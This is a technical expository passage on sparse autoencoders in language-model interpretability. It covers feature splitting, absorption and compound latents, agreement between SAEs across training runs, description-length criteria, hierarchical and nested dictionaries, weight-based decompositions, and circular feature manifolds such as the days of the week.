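In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs learn compounds. Their toy network stored two pairs of features in two dimensions, and each example contained one feature from each pair, such as a colour and a shape. The SAEs mostly learned these combinations at almost every setting of the penalty and learning rate. Even when three quarters of the examples contained only one feature, the SAEs did not reliably find the single features.

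Readers reasonably objected that an SAE is trained only on activation vectors, which contain no record of the directions the researchers had in mind when they made the data. In the examples that always paired two features, the vectors varied most along the diagonals, so the combinations were arguably the natural directions. Anders agreed for the simplest data set, in which the two features always had the same strength. The toy case is also unusually favourable to compounds, because two pairs of features have exactly four combinations, so the compounds need no extra latents. With larger sets of features, the researchers expected SAEs to recover the simple features.

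The sparsity setting also affects which features an SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines SAEs for which researchers set the average number of active latents. If too few are active, the SAE mixes features that tend to occur together, because this improves the reconstruction. It also mixes them if too many are active. The right number recovers the true features in toy models, but most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. Some compounds may therefore come from poor settings, although Chanin and colleagues concluded that better settings alone would not fix absorption.

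### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both survive

The labrador example compares two particular dictionaries. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asked more generally what must be true of a dictionary if no small change to it lowers the loss. The analysis uses an idealised SAE with the same two-part loss, in which each vector gets the activities that minimise this loss, without the limits of an encoder.

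The honest dictionary fails this test. If we tilt the labrador direction towards the dog direction by an angle $\varepsilon$, the labrador latent's activity must rise to $1/\cos\varepsilon$ to keep rebuilding $(1,1)$ perfectly, while the dog latent's falls to $1-\tan\varepsilon$. At 10 degrees, the total activity has already fallen from 2 to about 1.84. At 45 degrees, the dog latent's activity reaches zero, the labrador latent has become the compound latent, and the total is about 1.41. Every increase in the tilt up to that point lowers the loss, so the loss does not keep training at the honest dictionary.

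The tilt works because the dog latent is active on every labrador, so its activity can always decrease. If the labrador latent were sometimes active when the dog latent was not, perfect reconstruction after the tilt would require the dog latent to have negative activity, which the SAE does not allow.

For any two latents $i$ and $j$ that are sometimes inactive together, Dorrell's condition reduces to

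$$1-\cos\theta_{ij}\;\le\;\frac{\max\{f_j(x):f_i(x)=0\}}{\text{mean of }f_j}.$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the latents' directions. The numerator is the highest activity that $j$ reaches while $i$ is inactive, and the denominator is the average activity of $j$ over all the data. If $i$ is "dog" and $j$ is "labrador", the labrador latent is never active while the dog latent is inactive, so the right side is zero. The left side must then be zero too, so the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a latent that is active only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction.

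The dictionary can avoid the conflict by having a separate latent for each breed, which is splitting, or by keeping a dog latent that is inactive on the breeds with their own latents, which is absorption. Either way, no two latents are active together. Dorrell regards absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

A small dictionary with only a dog latent may not isolate the general concept either. If labradors are always dogs, the dog latent in an optimal dictionary must include some of the labrador direction, even though the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular.

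Many other latents pass the test easily. When the two directions are perpendicular, the left side is 1, so $j$ only has to reach its average activity on some input where $i$ is inactive. Latents for rare, independent properties do this, so the theory does not predict that every simple latent will turn into a compound at a given dictionary size.

Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents. The 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the total to 77 million pairs, still without a violation.

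To show that a dictionary could fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE to data unlike its training data. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia, it is active so often that it is on whenever a second latent, for words like "as" and "like", is on. In the original English data, the second latent was almost always active without the first. Applying the SAE to other layers of GPT-2 also caused violations, with 22 pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, compared with none at layer 8, where it was trained.

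The result fits the theory, but the pairwise test is easy to pass. It uses the maximum activity, so a single token on which "labrador" is active without "dog" can be enough for the pair to pass. A dictionary could therefore contain many near-hierarchies and still have no violations. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it does not show that an SAE is optimal.

Even so, the test matters for how we interpret a dictionary. An optimal dictionary would have no strict hierarchy whatever GPT-2 represents, so finding none among 14 million pairs doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks general concepts with specific ones under them. A different version of the loss would not necessarily help. Templeton and colleagues let directions have any length and weight the penalty by that length, but Dorrell shows that this version has the same optimal solutions, apart from scale.

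### Where splitting ends

If the dictionary can grow without limit, the labrador calculation applies to every activation vector. Suppose that an SAE rebuilds a vector from several latents, whose directions $d_i$ all have length 1. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$\|\hat x-b_{\text{dec}}\|=\Big\|\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|\;\le\;\sum_i f_i\|d_i\|=\sum_i f_i.$$

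The right side is the total activity of the latents. The left side is the activity that one latent would need if it pointed straight from the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the reconstructed vector. The two are equal only if all the active latents point the same way. Otherwise, a single new latent gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. With an unlimited supply of latents, the loss is lowest when each vector activates at most one latent.

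Vectors can share a latent if they lie on the same ray, a line that starts at the offset and runs in one direction. With an offset of zero, the labrador vectors $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ lie on one ray, so a single latent can rebuild both with different activities. The vector $(1,0.5)$ lies on another ray and needs its own latent. Splitting therefore ends once each ray of data has a latent. Vectors very close to the offset don't need one, because the penalty would outweigh the improvement in reconstruction.

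Splitting ends early for simple data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. Activation vectors in a language model vary in many ways at once, so probably few of them lie on exactly the same ray. Splitting would then continue until the dictionary had nearly one latent for every vector. For the 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues used, that could mean billions of latents, each for one token in one text. Such a latent would be a poor candidate for a belief, since a model is supposed to be able to hold the same belief on more than one occasion, such as the belief that the museum closes on Mondays.

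This counts heavily against the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would recover the model's true features. In a weaker form of the fine-grained reading, which is still possible, the dictionary matches the true features at some intermediate size and then goes on splitting them. But the loss would keep falling past that size, so we couldn't use the loss to identify it.

Ordinary SAEs may never reach the limit. A commenter on Till's post noted that a latent aimed at one direction will usually also respond to vectors in nearby directions, unless all the vectors have the same length. A simple encoder can't always prevent this, because it only compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Dorrell's idealised SAE has no such restriction. In practice, then, splitting stops because of the encoder, the training or the researcher's choice of dictionary size, none of which depends on how many concepts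 the model has.

### When a broad latent costs less

In the cases so far, narrow latents have lowered the penalty, but they can raise it when several specific things appear together, because each one needs its own latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when a broad latent gives a lower penalty. They use "absorption" to mean that several specific concepts merge into one shared direction, whereas Chanin and colleagues use it to mean that a general latent is inactive on some of its cases.

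Suppose a family of concepts, such as fruits, shares a direction $v$ of length 1. Each fruit also has a distinctive direction $r_i$ of length 1, perpendicular to $v$ and to the other fruits' distinctive directions. The direction for fruit $i$ is $v+\alpha r_i$, where $\alpha$ measures how distinctive the fruits are. If a text mentions $k$ fruits, its activation vector is the sum of their directions. In this version of the loss, the penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent, regardless of how active it is.

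With a latent for each fruit, the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is $\lambda k$. With only a latent for fruit in general, the penalty is $\lambda$, but the reconstruction misses all $k$ distinctive parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2k$. The single broad latent costs no more when

$$\alpha^2k+\lambda\le\lambda k,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda\ge\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

Suppose a recipe mentions an apple, a banana and a pear, and $\alpha=0.5$. The threshold for $\lambda$ is then 0.375. At $\lambda=0.3$, the three narrow latents give a lower loss (0.9) than the broad one (1.05). At $\lambda=0.5$, the broad latent gives a lower loss (1.25) than the narrow ones (1.5), even though the activation vector is the same. If the recipe mentions only one fruit, the narrow latent gives the lower loss at any $\lambda$.

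This formula compares only two pure strategies, and a trained dictionary can mix them. Zhang and colleagues compared the two strategies on simulated data for 30 combinations of family size and distinctiveness. The better strategy always switched within 15% of the predicted point, which mainly confirms the algebra. When they trained SAEs on simulated data, the results closely matched the prediction for 12 of 16 combinations. The other four involved families of 16 concepts, where the SAEs kept a general latent alongside latents for the distinctive parts.

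The evidence from a real language model is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues studied Pythia-160m, a small open model, using families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. They predicted a negative correlation, but the test they had planned in advance gave +0.41, which they traced to the number of words in each family. They then developed another measure, based on how closely the dictionary's directions matched the general and the specific concepts. On families not used to develop it, the correlations were −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another, as the theory predicted. But the SAEs capped the number of active latents and had no explicit penalty, so these results support the general pattern more than the exact threshold.

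They also pushed the model's activation vectors along the general direction for a family and, separately, along a specific one. Both raised the model's score for the general category by the same median amount. This shows that this group of directions affects the model's output, but it gives no reason to choose the general level over the specific one.

### What a split shows about the model

Splitting on its own is no evidence about how the model divides its concepts. Two models could produce exactly the same activation vectors for texts about dogs but use them differently. In one, later layers use the dog direction and the labrador direction separately, with the dog direction serving for anything that is true of all dogs. In the other, later layers respond only to particular combinations of directions, and never to dogs in general. The data and loss for an SAE trained on these vectors would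 be the same in both cases, so it could learn the same dictionary.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draws a similar distinction between features of the activations, which help explain the statistical structure of the vectors, and features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. This distinction is also a reason to doubt that simple parts are the real units because, as one of the researchers noted in a reply to a reader, activation vectors may have a structure of simple parts that the model does not use. So the compound reading may be right about why the penalty produces narrow latents, but its assumption that the model works with the simple parts may be wrong.

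The model may still have the divisions that a dictionary shows. An SAE computes its latents' activities from the activation vector alone, so it can't separate two cases that have the same vector. When Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionary gained a latent for base64 strings that encode text, the vectors must have carried some information about whether a string encoded text. The model may also have a general category for base64 that the larger dictionary no longer represents with a single latent. To find out which of these distinctions the model uses, researchers have to study what later layers do with the vectors.

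## Can a better method find the one right set of features?

Splitting, absorption and compounds all come from the way researchers train ordinary SAEs, so a better method might avoid them and find the canonical units that Leask and colleagues were looking for. Because canonical units are unique by definition, a method that finds them must return the same units on every run.

### Training the same dictionary twice

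An SAE's weights start as random numbers, which training adjusts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in these starting numbers. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the directions the latents add and once on the patterns the encoder detects. A latent counted as shared if it had the same match both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Meta's larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure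 was 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was paired with in another dictionary responds to characters inside longer words. Agreement also fell as the dictionaries grew, which counts against the idea that larger dictionaries will converge on the true features.

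These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active latents for each vector and set the rest to zero. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more, which fits the 94% that Leask and colleagues found for two small GPT-2 dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of SAE type in more detail. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different random start. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did, but few latents were close to that average. Most recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

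The table gives their results for several types of SAE. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
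| Sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

More training helped, but after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the latents in the main TopK setting still appeared in almost no other run.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They paired latents in much the same way but reported the average similarity of the pairs instead of the share above a threshold. The average was 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This is close to a best case, because they tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement. Similarity was also much lower for rare latents than for common ones. The rarest group,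 active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, averaged 0.51, while the most common group averaged 0.96. A latent for one museum's closing day would presumably be among the rare ones.

Song and colleagues also found that TopK SAEs agreed more than SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the reverse of the other two results. One possible reason is that many latents in their penalised SAEs were rarely active, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to reactivate inactive latents. Whatever the reason, a single figure for how well SAEs agree would be misleading.

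There is also a theoretical argument for agreement. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about two dictionaries of the same size that both rebuild the data perfectly with $k$ active latents. Suppose that, within each dictionary, different combinations of $k$ latents never give the same vector. If the data contain enough suitable vectors, the two dictionaries must then be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. For $m$ latents, the theorem guarantees that the following number of vectors can be enough:

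$$k\binom{m}{k}^2.$$

For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the formula gives about $10^{363}$ vectors. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a toy test with 16 features, 3 of them active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 vectors, but TopK SAEs came close to the true features with 50,000. The need for perfect reconstruction is a more serious obstacle, since every SAE in the table leaves about a tenth of the variance or more unexplained.

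Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that there are no true features. In another of Song and colleagues' toy tests, the data had 80 true features and the dictionary had 160 latents. The dictionaries matched the true features well, at 0.95, but dictionaries from different runs matched each other less well, at 0.77. This happened because the spare latents gave each true feature several good matches, and different runs learned different ones.

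Gerasimov and colleagues found another way for this to happen. They generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two directions are enough to describe any point in a plane, and many pairs work, so different runs used different directions. Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where the unstable latents from different runs occupy roughly the same subspace even though individual latents do not match.

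Removing the unstable latents in GPT-2 harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of the unstable latents, compared with 11% of the stable ones. The stable latents are therefore a better place to start looking for a belief.

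But recurrence is a weak test of whether a latent is a real unit. A method that simply listed a layer's neurons would produce the same result every time, and many neurons are polysemantic. Agreement can also rise because a method builds in more assumptions, which is how Gerasimov and colleagues interpret the result for HierarchicalTopK. And since each comparison holds the dictionary size fixed, it can't show which size is right. Dictionaries with 16,384 latents could all have one latent for closed buildings, while dictionaries twice that size all have separate latents for museums and shops.

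### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

A latent that is easy to describe seems more likely to be something the model uses. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and trained SAEs on the results. Such models predict text very poorly, so we can safely assume they have no beliefs about museums.

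For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from examples of text on which they were active. It then used each description to judge which marked tokens in other examples had activated the latent. The scores for these judgments were similar for random and trained weights in the largest model, but differed more in the smallest models. When the researchers instead gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

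One explanation is that the text itself has sparse structure. Most words are rare, and a random network may keep different words apart well enough for an SAE to find them. This fits the finding that most latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the usual scores did not measure this difference.

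A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026), randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. In this experiment, which Shi and colleagues describe, partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour with latents. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

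Recurrence does better on this kind of test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions could still score well. So the latents that recur in a trained model probably reflect something it has learned, though the test doesn't show how finely to divide it.

### Choosing the description with the fewest bits

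The ordinary loss charges nothing for a larger dictionary, which is why it favours splitting without limit. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to charge for it by using minimum description length, a general principle for choosing the explanation that takes the fewest bits to state. Imagine sending activation vectors to a friend who has the decoder. For each vector, you have to say which latents are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ latents are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the message needs at most about

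$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)\ \text{bits}.$$

A larger dictionary lowers $L_0$, but each active latent takes more bits to name. For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits for each strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activations takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a latent for every possible text of 128 tokens needs about 2,000 bits by the same formula. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, which seems to be a slip, but the SAE needs the fewest bits either way.) This criterion therefore rules out the extremely wide dictionary, unlike the ordinary loss.

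It also sometimes rejects compounds. Suppose that feature $A$ is a mention of a museum, feature $B$ is a mention of Monday, and each is simply present or absent. Saying whether something with probability $p$ is present takes on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. With one latent for each feature, the cost is $H(p_A)+H(p_B)$. The alternative is to have three latents, for museums without Mondays, Mondays without museums, and both together. If both are present with probability $p_{AB}$, the cost is then

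$$H(p_A-p_{AB})+H(p_B-p_{AB})+H(p_{AB}).$$

The dictionary with three latents always has fewer active on average, so a rule that only counts active latents always selects it. A rule that minimizes description length selects it only if the two features occur together often enough. Suppose each feature is present in 10% of texts. If they are independent, both are present in 1%, and the description is shorter with two latents, at 0.938 bits against 0.954. If both are present in 5%, the description is shorter with three latents, at 0.859 bits against 0.938. The switch happens when the features occur together in about 2.5% of texts, or two and a half times as often as chance.

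That point depends on the texts. A collection of travel guides might mention museums and Mondays together often enough to justify the compound, while a collection of novels would not. The same model would then have a latent for museums on Mondays according to the guides but not according to the novels. The text that the model learned from would be a reasonable choice, but we also have to choose a code, and no code seems equally natural.

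Ayonrinde and colleagues use animals and birds to show why the choice of code matters. Suppose that 40% of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. If the code encodes every latent separately, "animal" and "bird" take $H(0.4)+H(0.2)=1.69$ bits per text. "Bird" and "animal other than a bird" take only 1.44 bits, so this code favours absorption. But a code can also encode whether there is a bird only when there is an animal. For the same texts, "animal" and "bird" then take $H(0.4)+0.4\,H(0.5)=1.37$ bits, so the general latent for animals is kept.

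When Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on images of handwritten digits, it selected a dictionary of pen strokes. Wider dictionaries contained something close to whole digits, and narrower ones contained small fragments. This result is encouraging because the researchers did not specify strokes in advance, but the level of detail the method found depends on the data, the code and the reconstruction error they were willing to accept. They did not test the method on a language model.

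### Keeping the broad latent

Other researchers have changed the training so that broad latents survive alongside narrow ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. On Gemma 2 2B, the smallest consisted of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Each has to rebuild the activation vector without help from latents outside it, and the loss adds up all the errors:

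$$L=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big\|x-b_{\text{dec}}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2+\text{a term for inactive latents}.$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the list of sizes. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for dogs but no room for breeds. If the dog latent were inactive on labradors, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct activations on texts about labradors badly, even if a labrador latent in the full dictionary made up for it there. Training therefore pushes the dog latent to stay active on labradors.

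This worked well on the first-letter task of Chanin and colleagues. With about 40 latents active at a time, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE with the same average number active. It needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. The drawbacks were small. The nested SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

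However, the researchers chose the five sizes. Whether dogs get a latent in the smallest dictionary depends on how much error that latent would remove compared with 2,048 other candidates, and a cutoff at 1,000 could change the result. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random during training, which avoids fixed cutoffs but still requires someone to choose how often each size comes up. The random version did slightly worse on their tests.

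The dog latent may also include some of the labrador direction, as in Dorrell's analysis of small dictionaries. Nesting is a good way to keep a latent for dogs, but it doesn't show that the model itself works at the level of "dog".

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) built the hierarchy into the dictionary more directly. Each latent below the top level has exactly one parent and can be active only when that parent is. Training also moves unused latents to parents that need more children. On GPT-2 Small, absorption and splitting were about as low as with nested dictionaries, although more latents were never active.

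Cao and colleagues also found that it is easy to see a hierarchy where there is none. In a common test, one latent counts as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. One latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", passed this test as the parent of a latent for political words, such as "Republican", because it was weakly active on them. They therefore also required the directions of both latents to resemble the direction of the narrower concept, as estimated by a probe. Tree SAEs had more pairs that met both conditions than the other types of SAE they tried.

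A tree allows each concept only one parent, so it can't place "blue square" under both "blue" and "square". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lets each latent have no parents, one or several. Its method proposes a set of parents for each latent, checks that the whole set predicts the latent better than smaller or different sets, and uses the resulting graph to adjust the dictionary. It repeats these steps until the graph and dictionary stabilize. In a toy model with 24 features, the method recovered every set of parents.

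On Gemma 2 2B, 65% of the latents had no parents and no children, about 18% had one parent, and 5% had several. One latent with several parents responds to the word "appellant" in legal disputes. Its three parents respond to language about appeals, words such as "appeal" in any context, and parties to a lawsuit. If most latents belong to no hierarchy when the method doesn't force them into one, a tree that includes every latent may be adding much of the structure itself. But these percentages depend on the thresholds Shen and colleagues set for what counts as a parent.

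The two groups' tests also favor different methods. Tree SAEs did best on the test Cao and colleagues designed. Shen and colleagues checked whether each relation held up on new text, whether the child added something to its parents, and whether a language model judged the relation to make sense. Only 19% of the relations in a Tree SAE passed all three checks, the lowest share of any method they compared, versus 70% for their own method. The two groups used different language models, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, each method did best at finding the kind of hierarchy its designers had in mind.

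*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes no hierarchy. It attributes splitting and absorption to the ordinary loss being computed on one activation vector at a time, so that nothing stops an SAE from using different latents for the same feature in different texts. It therefore adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of vectors. For each latent, the penalty squares the activities across the batch, adds them up and takes the square root. Splitting a feature increases this penalty. If one dog latent is active at strength 1 on 100 texts, the penalty is $\sqrt{100}=10$, but if two latents cover 50 texts each, it is $\sqrt{50}+\sqrt{50}\approx14.1$.

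The penalty would merge unrelated features if it applied to every pair of latents, so it applies only to a latent and its nearest neighbour, and is stronger when their directions are more similar. On Gemma 2 2B, it reduced splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse, although nested dictionaries reduced both further.

Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty works against absorption only when a certain condition holds, as it did for 88% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they examined. For a typical pair, their formula implies that the penalty starts to work against absorption once the narrow latent has taken over about a tenth of the general feature. Below that point, a little more absorption still lowers the penalty.

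The method also assumes that two latents with similar directions are probably the same feature. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress features that are distinct. For example, the eleven San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet have similar directions, so a strong enough penalty would tend to merge them whether or not the model uses them separately.

### Decomposing the weights

All these methods describe activation vectors, which may have structure that the model never uses. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, decomposed the weights instead. They looked for components that add up to the model's weights, keeping each component as simple as possible and the number needed for any one input as small as possible. In a toy network with five features in two dimensions, like the one Elhage and colleagues studied, they found one component for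 each feature.

Weight decomposition leaves less room for splitting because the components have to add up to the original weights. An SAE can add a latent for every breed of dog, each with its own copy of the dog direction, but if a weight decomposition gave every breed a full copy of the weights that process dogs, the components would add up to more than the original weights. Weight components are also better candidates than latents for standing beliefs, which have to persist even when the input contains nothing relevant.

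But the method has to balance using few components against keeping each one simple, and the researchers decide how much each goal counts. Merging two mechanisms that usually work together, for example, gives fewer but more complex components. A successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), is less sensitive to such settings, but it divides the weights into very small pieces. Someone then has to decide which pieces belong together, which again means choosing a level of detail. Both papers tested their methods on small networks built for the purpose, so their results don't show whether a large language model has one natural decomposition.

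### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can also change the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing almost all of their weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For each of a set of simple tasks, they removed every unit the task did not need. The parts that remained were about 16 times smaller than those left in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

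One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early part of the model computes whether a token is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later part uses the first result to find the opening mark and the second to choose the closing one. The model therefore has both the general category and the finer distinction, and uses them for different jobs. We can see which unit does what from the connections, without choosing a dictionary size.

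This is the clearest case of a level of detail that belongs to a model and not to its description. But the researchers partly set that level themselves by deciding how few connections the model could have. Training such a model also takes at least a hundred times as much computation as training an equally capable ordinary one. Two models can predict text equally well while dividing the computation differently among their units, so finding a unit for quotation marks in the sparse model doesn't show that an ordinary model has one.

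## What if the model stores a continuous shape and not a list?

The methods described so far all produce a list of separate units, but some concepts don't divide naturally that way. Temperature and time of day, for example, vary continuously. A model may store such a concept as a curve or surface, called a manifold, in the space of activation vectors, with similar values close together.

An SAE can describe a curve by covering it with latents, each active on one stretch. A larger dictionary can cover the same curve with more latents, each active on a shorter stretch. These latents would look like newly discovered features, even though the model represents only one curve.

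### Seven days on a circle

The smallest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues studied has one latent for the days of the week. The largest has ten, of which three are active on every day and seven are active on one day each. The single latent's direction lies close to the average of the seven day latents, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 arranges the days in order around a circle, so this may not be the ordinary split it looks like.

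"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. Days, months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in GPT-2, as did days and months in the larger model Mistral 7B. The vectors also vary in strength, so the whole structure is closer to a cone.

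In a simplified version, number the days $k=0,\dots,6$ and give them the directions

$$d_k=\left(a,\;b\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\;b\sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right),\qquad a^2+b^2=1.$$

The average of the seven is $(a,0,0)$, because the other two entries cancel. The small dictionary's latent therefore points along the axis of the cone and indicates only that a text mentions a weekday. The day latents also capture the angle around the axis, which determines the day. In this picture, the broad latent and the narrow ones are partial descriptions of one shape.

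Needing two numbers doesn't make something a two-dimensional feature, since a model could store latitude and longitude as two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of its coordinates divides it into parts $a$ and $b$ in either of these ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
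- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and in one of them $b$ is always zero. Breeds of dog are an example if each breed has its own direction.

A circle passes the first test, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values, whichever way we turn the axes. The second test would be harder to pass if the days were exactly seven points, because a line through any two of them would contain two sevenths of the data, which could count as a separate case. A continuous circle would not have this problem.

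Real data are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured how nearly a feature meets each condition. They calculated the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation, and the largest share of the data that fits in a narrow band. For GPT-2's weekdays, the results were 0.95 bits and 48%. All three circles ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a combined score. They acknowledge that such degrees may be subjective, and that a statistical definition doesn't show how a model uses a feature.

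They therefore intervened on the circle while models solved problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They trained a probe to find the plane in which the starting day lies on a circle. They then moved the activation vector to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over the problems. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When they tried a grid of points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

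GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 problems right, even though it has the circle. So finding the same shape in two models doesn't show that it plays the same causal role in both.

These experiments used only the seven days, so they don't show whether the model represents anything between them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggested checking whether a model represents midnight on Tuesday as between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test with phrases such as "very late on Tuesday". In Mistral, the late version of each day lay towards the next day and the early version towards the previous one.

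Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) also provide causal evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They moved activation vectors in Llama 3.1 8B from one day's average to another's in 50 steps. The model's answer passed through the days in order when they followed the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they took a straight line through the interior. Between two neighbouring days on the curve, probability shifted gradually from one to the other, so a point there may represent uncertainty about the day rather than a time such as midnight.

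### How a curve uses up latents

Splitting can lower the ordinary loss until every ray of data has its own latent, and a circle has infinitely many rays. Suppose that $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and that the two nearest latents rebuild each point exactly. Their total activity, averaged over the circle, is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Extra latents always lower the sparsity penalty, but by less and less as this value approaches its minimum of 1. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs of these three sizes on such a circle, and the larger ones did cover it with smaller tiles.

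Their concern was that a dictionary might spend its latents on common curves and miss rare features. In their model, feature $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of cases, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents. Training then amounts to dividing $N$ latents among the features to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad\text{where}\quad p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)},\quad L_i(n)\propto n^{-\beta}.$$

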